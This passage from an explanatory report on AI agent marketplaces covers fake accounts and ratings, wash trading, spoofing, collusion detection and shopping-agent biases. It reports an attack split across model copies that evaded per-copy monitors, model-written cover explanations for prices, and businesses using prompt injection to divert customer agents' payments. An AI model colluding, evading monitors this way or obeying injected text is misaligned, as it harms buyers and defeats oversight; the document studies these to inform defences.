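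Operators hold their agents' written reasoning and can edit or delete it. They could publish a sealed record of each log on the blockchain as they trade, which would expose later changes. But the record would not prove that the reasoning determined the price, because an operator could set prices with one program and ask a language model to write a harmless explanation for them.

Probes need even more access. Mohsin and Rahman note that theirs require the internal states of every agent, which rules out outside monitoring of closed models that customers reach through a company's servers. The company itself could run a probe, and if several translators used its model, it might see more of a cartel than any other party could. But it would see only one side of an agreement between a Claude agent and a Gemini agent.

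A model company would also have to work out which of its customers' agents were trading in the same market. Makins and colleagues (2026), whose work Mohsin and Rahman summarise, divided an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that examined one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

Operators that run open models on their own computers could record the activations, but a cartel member could submit recordings from an honest run, so an auditor would have to confirm which model ran and what text it processed. ERC-8004's withdrawn Validation Registry might have supported part of this check. For now, probes are more practical for a firm that runs many agents itself and wants to know whether any of them has picked up an instruction to collude.

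## Fake identities and manufactured reputations

A buyer that cannot inspect a stranger's agent can still check its ratings from earlier customers. These ratings are useful because many separate customers are unlikely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie. But in an open marketplace, one operator can register a hundred accounts and write all the reviews itself.

### Why free accounts undermine reputation

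Peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work without a central operator, had problems with fake identities long before AI agents did. Many relied on redundancy, such as storing copies of a file on ten computers so that one bad machine would do no harm. Douceur pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that redundancy fails when one participant poses as many, for example by secretly running seven of the ten computers. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

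A marketplace could require every new account to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. An operator with fifty computers can pass for fifty accounts at once, so the test counts operators correctly only if they all have similar computing power. All accounts must also take the test at the same time, or one computer can pass it for one account after another.

An operator can use fake accounts to praise its own agents or to attack a rival's. It can also escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. For example, a translation agent with terrible ratings can register again with a clean record. Buyers could protect themselves by distrusting all new sellers, but honest newcomers would then struggle to find their first customers.

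### Who rates the agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, about 155,000 in all. Only 3–15% of registrations named a service, and even that may overstate how many agents were working. The researchers' summary calls these services live, but the analysis checked only that the registration file listed them. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 agents with ratings had no registration file, so the registry gave buyers no way to contact them.

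On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without a payment record or a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never sent the kind of stablecoin payment that x402 uses. Some of them may have paid from a different wallet or tried a free service, but a buyer cannot tell that from their ratings.

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be working together by tracing who first funded each account. A new account on these blockchains needs a little of the local currency to pay network fees. The researchers looked up who sent each reviewer its first funds, then who first funded that sender, and so on. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. Two reviewers on different blockchains are also linked if the same account funded both. The researchers flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way as coordinated.

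| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of these left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

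Removing the flagged ratings would leave 82% of rated agents across the three blockchains with no ratings. Among agents that kept some, the score typically fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base. Sellers praising themselves could explain the drop on Ethereum, especially as it was larger, about 16 points, for agents that listed a service, but this does not explain the results on the other two chains well.

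### When the flag is wrong

Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which pays withdrawals from its own accounts. Two strangers who withdraw from the same exchange to new wallets will share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but they don't describe excluding the ordinary accounts that exchanges often pay from. If 700 of 1,000 honest reviewers had funded their wallets from five large exchanges, the method could flag all 700 even if the market had no fake accounts.

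The researchers give no false-positive rate. They could estimate one by applying the same test to accounts known to belong to different people and counting how many it links.

Flagged reviewers left 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that cited a payment. The researchers traced 669 of the 770 to actual payments, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment. Nearly all of these payments went into one platform's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the job is done. The reviewers may have been paying their own operator's agents or copying other people's payment details from the public ledger. But the platform may also have set up wallets for its customers, which would make honest buyers look coordinated.

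The flag can also miss fake accounts. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, so the basic test did not catch them. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing the transactions further. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

Behaviour like this is better evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. But coordinated reviewers are not necessarily dishonest. A company that automatically tests thousands of agents might post its results from several wallets. Of the group's ratings, 73% were exactly 70, which would be an odd score for a seller to give itself.

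In either case, a buyer should treat the group as one opinion instead of 20. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each funding group's influence on a score, which is less drastic than deleting the group's ratings. But this limit would still count hundreds of honest customers of one exchange as a single reviewer.

### The price of a better score

The ERC-8004 contract can calculate a plain average of whichever ratings a buyer selects. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target τ, provided its value is

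(n + 1) × τ − n × m.

A translator with 20 ratings that average 84 can raise its average to 90 with a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 84 = 210. Most reviewers use a scale from 0 to 100, but the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸. A negative rating can lower an average in the same way. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

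If a buyer ignores anything above 100, the translator needs more ratings. The number of perfect scores required is

n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ),

rounded up, which here is 20 × 6 ÷ 10 = 12. At Base's median fee, these cost 3.2 cents in total, less than the price of one translation. On each blockchain, the median agent could reach 90 with a single perfect score. Using the median instead of the average would stop extreme values from having much effect, but with free accounts it only raises the bill. The translator could outvote its 20 earlier customers with 21 fake ratings, for less than 6 cents.

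The averages would be meaningless to buyers even if every reviewer were honest, because reviewers enter different kinds of numbers. Some enter 1 to record that an agent responded, others give marks out of 5 or 100, and some enter the agent's revenue in dollars.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with what agents earn. Among agents on Base to which they could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. This ratio exaggerates the profit from cheating, because the $0.70 is the agent's total revenue, not the extra revenue from a better score. Nobody has yet shown that buyers lose money by relying on these scores.

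### One seller with many names

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how AI buyers cope with a seller that keeps replacing its accounts. In their simulation, twelve seller accounts offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One operator ran up to nine of these accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each account. A buyer that paid $30,000 for a car worth $5,000 lost $25,000.

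Buyers saw up to five listings a round. In the main results, they also saw each seller's reputation (the share of positive votes among its last ten) but never its name. New accounts started with a reputation of 80%. When one of the dishonest operator's accounts fell below 30%, the operator closed it and opened a new one.

The buyers, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 depending on the test, avoided the fake accounts fairly well. With three fake accounts, the dishonest operator took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it had three-quarters of the accounts but took only 10–17% of revenue. Bids fell from about ten a round to six as the number of fake accounts rose from three to nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to growing suspicion among buyers, but there were also fewer honest sellers to buy from.

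Some buyers received a prompt to compare each price with the normal range for the claimed quality, and to consider the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With six fake accounts and Gemini buyers, the prompt reduced the dishonest operator's share of revenue by about 30% and moved buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

### Price spirals

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* had no fake accounts, but many of its sellers still went bankrupt. Five firms sold an identical product at the same unit cost to them, and about 30 consumers a day each compared a few firms' prices and bought from the cheapest. When each consumer saw three prices, 87% of the firms running on Gemini went bankrupt within a year, and the survivors faced so little competition that the average final price was 3.4 times cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt and the final price was 3.7 times cost. All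 the Claude firms survived and charged about 1.9 times cost.

The market's rules partly explain why this experiment produced price wars rather than the cartel-like prices of earlier ones. Each firm paid 2 a day in overheads and, by the paper's profit formula, a daily tax of 5% on its cash. If five firms split 30 sales equally, each had to charge about 1.33 to cover its overheads. When consumers could see all five prices, the cheapest firm won every sale as long as it had stock. A firm that sold nothing would have used up its starting cash of 500 in about 51 days, so bankruptcies were likely however sensibly the agents behaved.

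Karten and colleagues then told some firms never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. When each consumer saw only one price, three of these "stabilising" firms kept bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%. With three stabilising firms but three prices visible to each consumer, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed. When consumers saw all five prices, over 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five firms had these instructions.

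### Training an agent to behave well

Since prompts weren't enough, the researchers trained Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, to act as a stabilising firm in one market and a careful buyer in the other. They used REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method. The model played through a simulated market and received a score, and the training made actions that led to above-average scores more likely. They trained only a small add-on to the model, about 1.3% of its size.

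The researchers also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The standard penalty could turn negative for individual words, which rewarded drift and made the training collapse, so they squared it. Frozen copies of the original model played the other traders. As the trained model improved, the researchers made its task harder by using fewer stabilising firms or more fake sellers.

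In the product market, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87% during training. The survival rate of untrained competitors also rose, from zero to 68%. Prices settled near 2, about twice the cost.

The used-car results are less impressive. The model's detection rate rose from 88% to 92% as the number of fake accounts grew from three to about seven. The model bought 11% of the fraudulent offers, but it accepted only 17–33% of honest ones. The detection and purchase rates add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that any refusal counted as a detection. If so, a buyer that refused almost everything would appear good at spotting fraud. Some refusals were unavoidable because a buyer could take only one car per round.

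Karten and colleagues combined the results from both markets into a score between 0 and 1. The trained model scored 0.79, the highest of 20 models, up from 0.47 before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Model size was a poor predictor of the score, since one model with 405 billion parameters scored 0.72 and another scored 0.18. The comparison favours the trained model because it had been trained in the same kinds of market.

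A more basic problem is that the score leaves out what buyers pay. It averages price stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit, so a cartel that kept prices high and steady, with no bankruptcies, would do well on three of the four. The trained firms hold their price at twice cost whatever rivals charge, which could itself interest a competition investigator.

### What each defence assumes

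Better-trained buyers still have to guess which accounts belong together. Other defences try to make fake accounts expensive, impossible or harmless.

**Proof of payment.** Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating cite a real transaction, such as an x402 payment. This assumes that the payer is independent of the seller, but an operator can buy from itself, as in a wash trade, and lose only the fees. If a platform kept 5% of each sale, a fake 8-cent translation would cost 0.4 cents plus the rating fee, and the twelve ratings in the earlier example would cost about 8 cents instead of 3. A strict check could also reject honest reviews, because several agents may share a wallet and all but one of the 669 payments the researchers traced went into the platform's escrow account, not directly to the seller.

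A reviewer could put down a deposit that it forfeits if someone proves its rating false. With a deposit of $1 and a 5% chance of being caught, each fake rating would cost 5 cents on average, and twelve would cost 60 cents. The scheme assumes someone can judge disputes reliably, which is difficult in a market with no central operator and no working Validation Registry. Deposits also give wealthy operators more influence, because they can afford more accounts.

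**Verified legal identity.** According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that only trusted certification could eliminate these attacks completely. A central authority must give each person or firm exactly one identity, but Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. People can get extra identities by borrowing a relative's documents, and firms can get them by setting up subsidiaries. Honest traders would also lose their anonymity, and the market would no longer be open to everyone. Unlike the other defences, though, even an imperfect identity check would let a defrauded buyer know whom to pursue.

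**Limits on trust.** A market can also allow unlimited accounts but limit how much money buyers risk on them. This assumes that honest agents are careful about whom they trust, and that at least a few participants are trustworthy from the start.

### Capping losses with a trust network

AgentValve, a protocol by Zhang and colleagues, takes this last approach. Agents form a network of one-way trust links, each with a monetary limit. A $10 link from one agent to another means that at most $10 of unresolved payments can rely on that link at any one time. A buyer can pay a stranger only if one or more chains of links can together carry the full amount.

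In the paper's main example, A and C are honest and B is a fraudster with four extra accounts. Two links, each with a capacity of 10 (say, $10), lead from the honest agents to B's group. B can create $1,000 links between its own accounts, but every payment from an honest agent has to cross one of those two links. The total at risk is therefore $20, however many accounts B creates.

Suppose an honest buyer pays $14 to one of B's accounts, using $10 of one outside link and $4 of the other. AgentValve's smart contract sends the money to the seller immediately and reserves $14 of trust along the route. If another honest buyer then tries to pay $8 to a different account in the group, the contract rejects the payment because only $6 of trust remains. Without this reservation, two buyers could rely on the same trust at the same time.

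The buyer's feedback decides what happens to the reserved trust:

- If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the $14 and adds a direct link of $14 from the buyer to the seller.
- If the buyer gives neutral feedback or misses the deadline, the contract releases the $14 and adds nothing.
- If the buyer complains, the contract permanently removes $14 from the route, which leaves B's whole group with $6.

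A complaint doesn't bring the buyer's money back. The $20 also limits losses only at any one moment. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and B can cheat them repeatedly. B could also do $14 of honest work before cheating, which would raise the limit to $34.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two systems that let each account receive payments in proportion to its ratings or its reported sales. With 10,000 fake accounts, honest buyers' exposure under those two systems was 10,000 times as high as with one, but under AgentValve it didn't change. This result follows directly from the design, so the simulation mainly checks the software and does little to test the idea.

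### Buyers that attack the network

A dishonest buyer can abuse complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this attack in two ways. The buyer's payment has to start on a link from one of the buyer's own accounts to an honest agent, and the buyer can create such a link only by paying an honest seller and giving positive feedback. The protocol also limits the length of each route.

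Suppose a route can have at most six links. The attacker pays an honest seller $10, gives positive feedback and gains a $10 link. It then sends $10 to a second account of its own along a six-link route. The first and last links involve the attacker's accounts, and the four in between connect honest agents. When the attacker complains about the second payment, the contract removes $10 from each link, including $40 of trust between honest agents. The attacker has spent only the first $10, because the second payment went to its own account.

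Zhang and colleagues prove that the trust destroyed is at most the attacker's payments to honest agents multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links. The multiplier here is 5, but they also give a tighter limit of 4, which this example reaches. The attacker's real cost may be lower than $10, because it received a service for its first payment and might get a refund.

Limiting how much trust is destroyed does not limit the disruption, because some links matter much more than others. The researchers built a test network of 1,628 links from Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents. Removing the most important link disconnected 12% of the pairs that had a route between them, and removing the top five disconnected 30%. In a denser artificial network, removing 1% of the links disconnected less than 1% of pairs.

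An attacker can also tie up trust, without destroying it, by repeatedly making payments and withholding feedback until the deadline. This leaves less capacity for honest buyers. Shorter routes reduce the problem, but Zhang and colleagues leave a fuller solution to future work.

### Fees, missing links and trusted starting points

At recent Ethereum prices, the simplest AgentValve payment costs between 4 and 21 cents in network fees, and posting positive feedback adds roughly 1.5 to 7.5 cents. For an 8-cent translation, the fees could exceed the price. The protocol makes more sense for larger purchases, or on a cheaper blockchain such as Base, where posting a rating costs about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum.

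Today's market also has too few links. In the Ethereum network, fewer than 2% of possible pairs of owners had any route between them. Of 100 sampled payments between owners who did, half failed, even when payments could be split across up to eight routes of up to ten links each. In artificial networks with six links per account, nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits. The Ethereum figures are optimistic because they treat every past transfer as a satisfactory purchase. OB-David likewise found that agents on Ethereum rarely rate one another, although many of their dealings may leave no trace on the blockchain.

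AgentValve's trust network starts from a set of accounts called TrustRoots, which are assumed to be honest. A new seller can buy its first link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a fraudster must pay $10 before it can cheat anyone out of $10. In the used-car simulation, replacement accounts were free. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, but they can reuse the link after every satisfied customer, while a fraudster loses it once a buyer complains.

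Someone still has to choose the TrustRoots. If one of them is dishonest, it can give fraudsters free links, and the fee no longer protects buyers who rely on that TrustRoot. AgentValve therefore needs a small amount of the central authority that Douceur thought necessary, although the TrustRoots don't have to know who anyone is.

AgentValve also does not reveal who owns the sellers. An operator that does good work through ten translation accounts will earn trust for each one, and can still pass them off as competitors.

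## Wash trades, false orders and the steering of other agents

An operator with several accounts can also trade with itself to make a market look busier than it is. This is a form of market manipulation, which means profiting from a false signal.

Manipulation works by misleading someone and, unlike collusion, needs only one party. A cartel's price may be too high, but it is genuine. Aggressive trading need not mislead anyone either. A translator that cuts its price to 5 cents may ruin a rival, but any customer can buy at that price. A trader that cancels an order because the market has moved has misled nobody, provided it was willing to trade when it placed the order.

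Sometimes the false signal appears only in a sequence of actions. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a study of a live market of AI agents, discusses pump-and-dump schemes, in which the organisers buy an asset, promote it and then sell to the outsiders they attracted. Each step can look acceptable by itself, so a wallet that checks payments one at a time could approve the whole scheme.

### Selling to oneself

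Suppose account A sells a digital token to account B for $100, and B sells it back for $100. The market records $200 of trade, but neither account's position has changed. If one operator owns both accounts, these are wash trades, which US law has banned since 1936.

Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, looked for wash trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges on Ethereum. For each token, they drew a graph with a point for every account and an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. They searched each graph for groups in which a path of arrows leads from each account to every other, because a token that returns to its first owner must travel in a loop. They kept groups that appeared at least 100 times, then checked whether the trades within each group cancelled out over an hour, a day or a week.

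The method treats trades as cancelling out if each account's purchases and sales differ by no more than 1% of the average trade size. Suppose A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells 100 to C, and C sells 99.5 to A. A ends up with half a token less than it started with, and C with half a token more. The average trade is 99.8 tokens, so the limit is about one token and the method flags all three trades. If C sold only 90 tokens back to A, the method would not flag any of them.

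The method flagged 4% of trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta, worth $159 million in total. In 84% of the flagged trades on EtherDelta, an account traded with itself, which an exchange could easily block. For about a tenth of the tokens on EtherDelta, almost all trades were flagged.

Victor and Weintraud note that looser settings could wrongly flag a speculator who sells tokens and soon happens to buy them back from the same person. Their strict settings make this unlikely but also miss more wash trades.

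### Traders that mostly meet each other

Outsiders can accidentally break a loop of wash trades. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Two wallets traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Then an outsider apparently took one of their orders, which left the pair with an unplanned position.

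Sirolly and colleagues look for wallets that repeatedly close their positions and trade mainly with other wallets that do the same. A wallet's starting score is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. The method then replaces each wallet's score with the average of its starting score and the volume-weighted average score of its trading partners. It repeats this step until the scores stop changing.

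Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. An honest dealer that buys and resells all day also starts at 1, but if its customers trade only with the dealer and hold their shares until the event is decided, they start at 0. The scores then settle at about 0.67 for the dealer and 0.33 for the customers. The method flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, so it does not flag the dealer's trades with these customers.

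Wash traders can lower their scores by trading with outsiders, but they have to do a lot of it. If outsiders score 0.3, a pair that does 5% of its trading with them still scores 0.97. To get below 0.8, the pair would have to do more than 40% of its trading with outsiders, which would expose it to real losses.

The method flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025, and the share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024. Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check identities, and many users hoped it would reward active traders with a new token. Users could therefore fake activity cheaply and possibly profit from it.

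Other estimates for Polymarket vary widely. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same scoring method to a selection of markets on when events would happen, and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only self-trades and immediate round trips, and found a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 markets. This figure is a lower bound because the rule ignores schemes that involve several accounts.

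No one can say which estimate is most accurate, because there is no list of confirmed wash trades to compare them with. Some of the flagged groups are hard to explain innocently. For example, 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded 116 million shares, almost entirely with each other, for a combined loss of $57.86. But the scoring method missed a wallet that sold and rebought 12,000 shares 280 times, because the wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares and so never closed its position.

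False alarms could be a bigger problem in a market of AI agents, where a few honest programs might buy from and resell to each other all day. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of joke cryptocurrencies, a first screen of price and volume data suggested 3,264 cases of wash trading, but detailed transaction records gave strong evidence for only 1,014 of them (31%). The rest may have been innocent or better hidden.

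### Fake payments between agents

A test based on positions doesn't work for x402 payments, because a buyer can't sell back a service such as a translation. Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents also trade automatically and repeatedly pay the same small amount, so these common warning signs fail too. The researchers therefore checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside a group of linked wallets.

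On Base, 21.2% of payments were classed as fictitious, and these carried 54% of the total value. Most of them came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The rest came from groups of wallets that had sent no money outside their own group.

This definition is strict enough to exclude some very suspicious activity. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single account, which returned 98.3% of the money to the wallets' original funder. Because the remaining $6,917 went elsewhere, Ling and colleagues counted these payments as internal to the group but not as fictitious. They make no claim about the operator's intent.

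Payment times provide another clue. Customers of advertised services tended to pay at particular hours, while wallets making fictitious payments did so at a nearly constant rate throughout the day. A score based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.85. The score can only support other evidence, because an honest agent on a fixed schedule would also pay day and night.

Fake payments are cheap to make because facilitators cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. The number of payments began its largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator introduced a charge on 1 January 2026. The charge may have deterred fake payments, but some large groups of wallets were winding down at about the same time.

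### Orders placed to be cancelled

Many exchanges publish an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. Traders use it to judge where the price is heading. In spoofing, a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders it plans to cancel.

Suppose agents trade computing time at about 50 cents an hour, and the order book contains buy orders for 100 hours and sell orders for 100 hours. A spoofer with 40 hours to sell adds buy orders for another 300 hours, priced slightly too low for anyone to accept. Buy orders now make up 80% of the book instead of 50%. An agent that has learned to expect a price rise in these conditions offers 51 cents. The spoofer sells it the 40 hours, gaining 40 cents at the buyer's expense, and cancels the false orders.

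*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested spoofing in a simulated market where one thousand traders relied on their own valuations and ten fast traders predicted prices from the order book. The study ran 1,160 trading days, with and without false orders, and found that spoofing harmed the fast traders. The harm grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. Agents that learn from the order book are therefore at risk even if they read it correctly.

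The simplest detectors flag orders that break fixed limits, and newer ones look for unusual patterns. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a method that calculates which false orders would be most profitable, then searches for orders that match. The method assumes that spoofers choose the most profitable orders.

Cancellations alone prove little, because an honest dealer that keeps updating its prices will cancel most of its orders. Timing is more informative. A dealer that has just sold 40 hours has more reason to buy replacements, so repeatedly cancelling its buy orders at that moment is suspicious. Researchers also lack confirmed cases for testing detectors. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which evaluates controls on AI trading agents, reports this gap in its own evidence.

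Cancelled orders may also never reach a public ledger. Polymarket, for example, matches orders on its own computers, as Sirolly and colleagues explain. Services sold through x402 usually have a listed price and no order book. The nearest equivalent to a false order there might be a buyer that keeps requesting prices and never pays, so that a seller's learning program treats its price as too high.

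*TradeGauntlet* discusses two market designs that could make spoofing less effective. An exchange can hide part of its order book, or limit how far the visible orders move prices. If traders counted no more than 150 hours on each side of the computing market, the false orders would raise the buy share to 60% instead of 80%. Both designs also give honest traders less information about genuine large orders.

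### Leading a rival's pricing program

A seller can steer its rivals without any false signal. Suppose one translator's program always charges half a cent less than its competitor. If the competitor knows this, its best price is 7.75 cents, which leads the program to charge 7.25. The competitor then earns about $331 a day and the program $381, compared with $320 each at the competitive price. The two sellers have no agreement, and the program's operator may not know what is happening.

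Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) studied this strategy in *Adversarial competition and collusion in algorithmic markets*, using simulated markets with two or three sellers. One seller learned how its rivals' algorithms responded to its prices, then used this knowledge to raise its own profit. It could do so at its rivals' expense, but they would eventually notice their losses and change or switch off their algorithms. They had no reason to intervene if it steered the market towards prices that raised every seller's profit.

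The researchers call this "adversarial collusion". It isn't manipulation as defined here, because customers can really buy at the leader's price. But it leaves a trace in the sellers' records. In the translator example, the leader would have a regret of about $41 a day and the follower about $13, so an audit might catch the leader. The follower's operator could remove the leader's opportunity by switching to a learning rule that is harder to exploit.

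### Shopping agents with predictable habits

Sellers can also exploit the habits of agents that shop for customers. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping site with six sellers of different quality. The site set how much its rankings depended on quality and how much on payments from sellers. The sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to sway AI agents. The site and the sellers learned by trial and error. The shopping agent was a formula that favoured products that ranked near the top of the list, carried badges or had tailored descriptions.

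| Who learned | Quality minus price, for buyers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Site only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Site and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers gained when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers had higher margins and could afford more persuasive descriptions. In another test, persuasion helped buyers as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking. When the ranking depended on payments alone, persuasion reduced buyers' surplus by 69%. A decentralised marketplace has no site owner, but buyers' agents still need a search service, and how it ranks sellers could matter just as much.

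Affonso calls the combined effect "vertical tacit collusion", although the site and the sellers don't respond to one another's strategies and neither could punish the other. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on biases that Affonso built into the shopping agent. One of them, the preference for products near the top, accounted for 79% of the harm by itself.

Evidence for that preference is mixed. Affonso relies partly on ACES, a benchmark for shopping agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. But in *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no preference when they chose among three identical businesses. The bias may depend on how many products an agent sees and how the site displays them.

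### False claims and first offers

*Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order meals or hire contractors through businesses' agents. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses misleading descriptions that included invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about competitors. Other businesses used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent.

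Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful prompt injection. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

Even models that resisted false claims strongly favoured the first offer they received. Across the models tested, agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first typically gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some tests.

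A bias toward early offers rewards sellers for speed when they should be competing on price and quality. A seller that benefits from it isn't manipulating anyone, because a quick reply is not a false signal. An operator can test its own agent by giving it identical offers in random order and checking whether it picks each position equally often. It could also have the agent wait for several offers before comparing them.

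Customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early. If so, an operator could harm buyers just by filling the search results with its own accounts.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which have since been replaced by newer ones. The buyers in Karten and colleagues' used-car market ran on models from 2026 and mostly avoided the dishonest seller, so resistance to false claims may have continued to improve. But those buyers saw all of each round's listings at once, so newer models may still favour the first offer to arrive.

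## Concentration of resources and the counting of independent traders

An operator that fills a buyer's search results with its own accounts also hides how much of the market it controls. To measure concentration, an analyst must find out which accounts belong to the same operator. Tests for collusion depend on the same information, because they use independent bidders for comparison. Ownership also affects how likely collusion is, since a few independent sellers can keep prices high more easily than many.

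Inferring ownership from the same bids that the test will examine is risky. Suppose an auditor assumes that any two accounts with very similar bids share an operator, and removes those pairs from the data. The remaining pairs will look almost independent because the most similar ones are gone. A threshold based on them will be too low and will flag honest traders. Xu and colleagues avoided this mistake in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, their study of Ethereum's block auctions. They used separate records of who ran which account to remove pairs with a common operator, regardless of how similar the bids were.

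### The Herfindahl index

If ten accounts each have 10% of sales, the Herfindahl index, or sum of squared market shares, is 10 × 10² = 1,000. If five of them belong to one operator, that operator has 50% of sales and the index is 50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized traders that would produce the same index, which is 10 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

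Counting two accounts with shares a and b as one trader raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Two accounts with 10% each add 200 points, while two with 1% each add only 2. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the largest accounts, but many small accounts can also matter. Fifty accounts with 1% each contribute 50 points if they are independent and 2,500 if one operator runs them all.

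Hidden common ownership always makes the index too low. But by the same formula, grouping accounts always raises the index, even if the accounts are unrelated, so a higher index is not evidence that an analyst has grouped them correctly.

### Forty bidders or twenty

Xu and colleagues calculated the index for one day of Ethereum block auctions in three ways. They measured each bidder's share of the top bids instead of its share of blocks sold, because the archive they used doesn't record which blocks were delivered.

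| What counts as one bidder | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding identity | 40 | 655 | 15.3 |
| Each known operator | 23 | 2,277 | 4.4 |
| Known operators, plus accounts that bid alike | 20 | 2,782 | 3.6 |

Counting by known operator raised the concentration index by 247.5%, and grouping accounts by behaviour as well brought the total increase to 324.5%. The market seemed to have about 15 equal competitors but had the equivalent of about four.

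Xu and colleagues recommend counting independent decision-makers because bids don't show whether several accounts belong to conspirators or to one operator. They think public data is sufficient for the count.

Their approach also disadvantages a cartel however it times its bids. If its members bid at the same moments, they look like one operator, and the index will count them as one. If they spread their bids out, an auditor can compare them with other bidders that act at different times. Those bidders are less alike, so the auditor can use a stricter threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that the stricter threshold would reduce the most a five-member cartel could take without crossing it from 10.6% of sellers' revenue to 4.6%.

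This is a good argument for counting, since accounts that always move together provide little competition, whoever owns them. But public data may not be enough to make the count. The ownership records covered only 24 of 48 block builders. One of the two sources could identify only builders that had won a block, and there was no third source to check either against.

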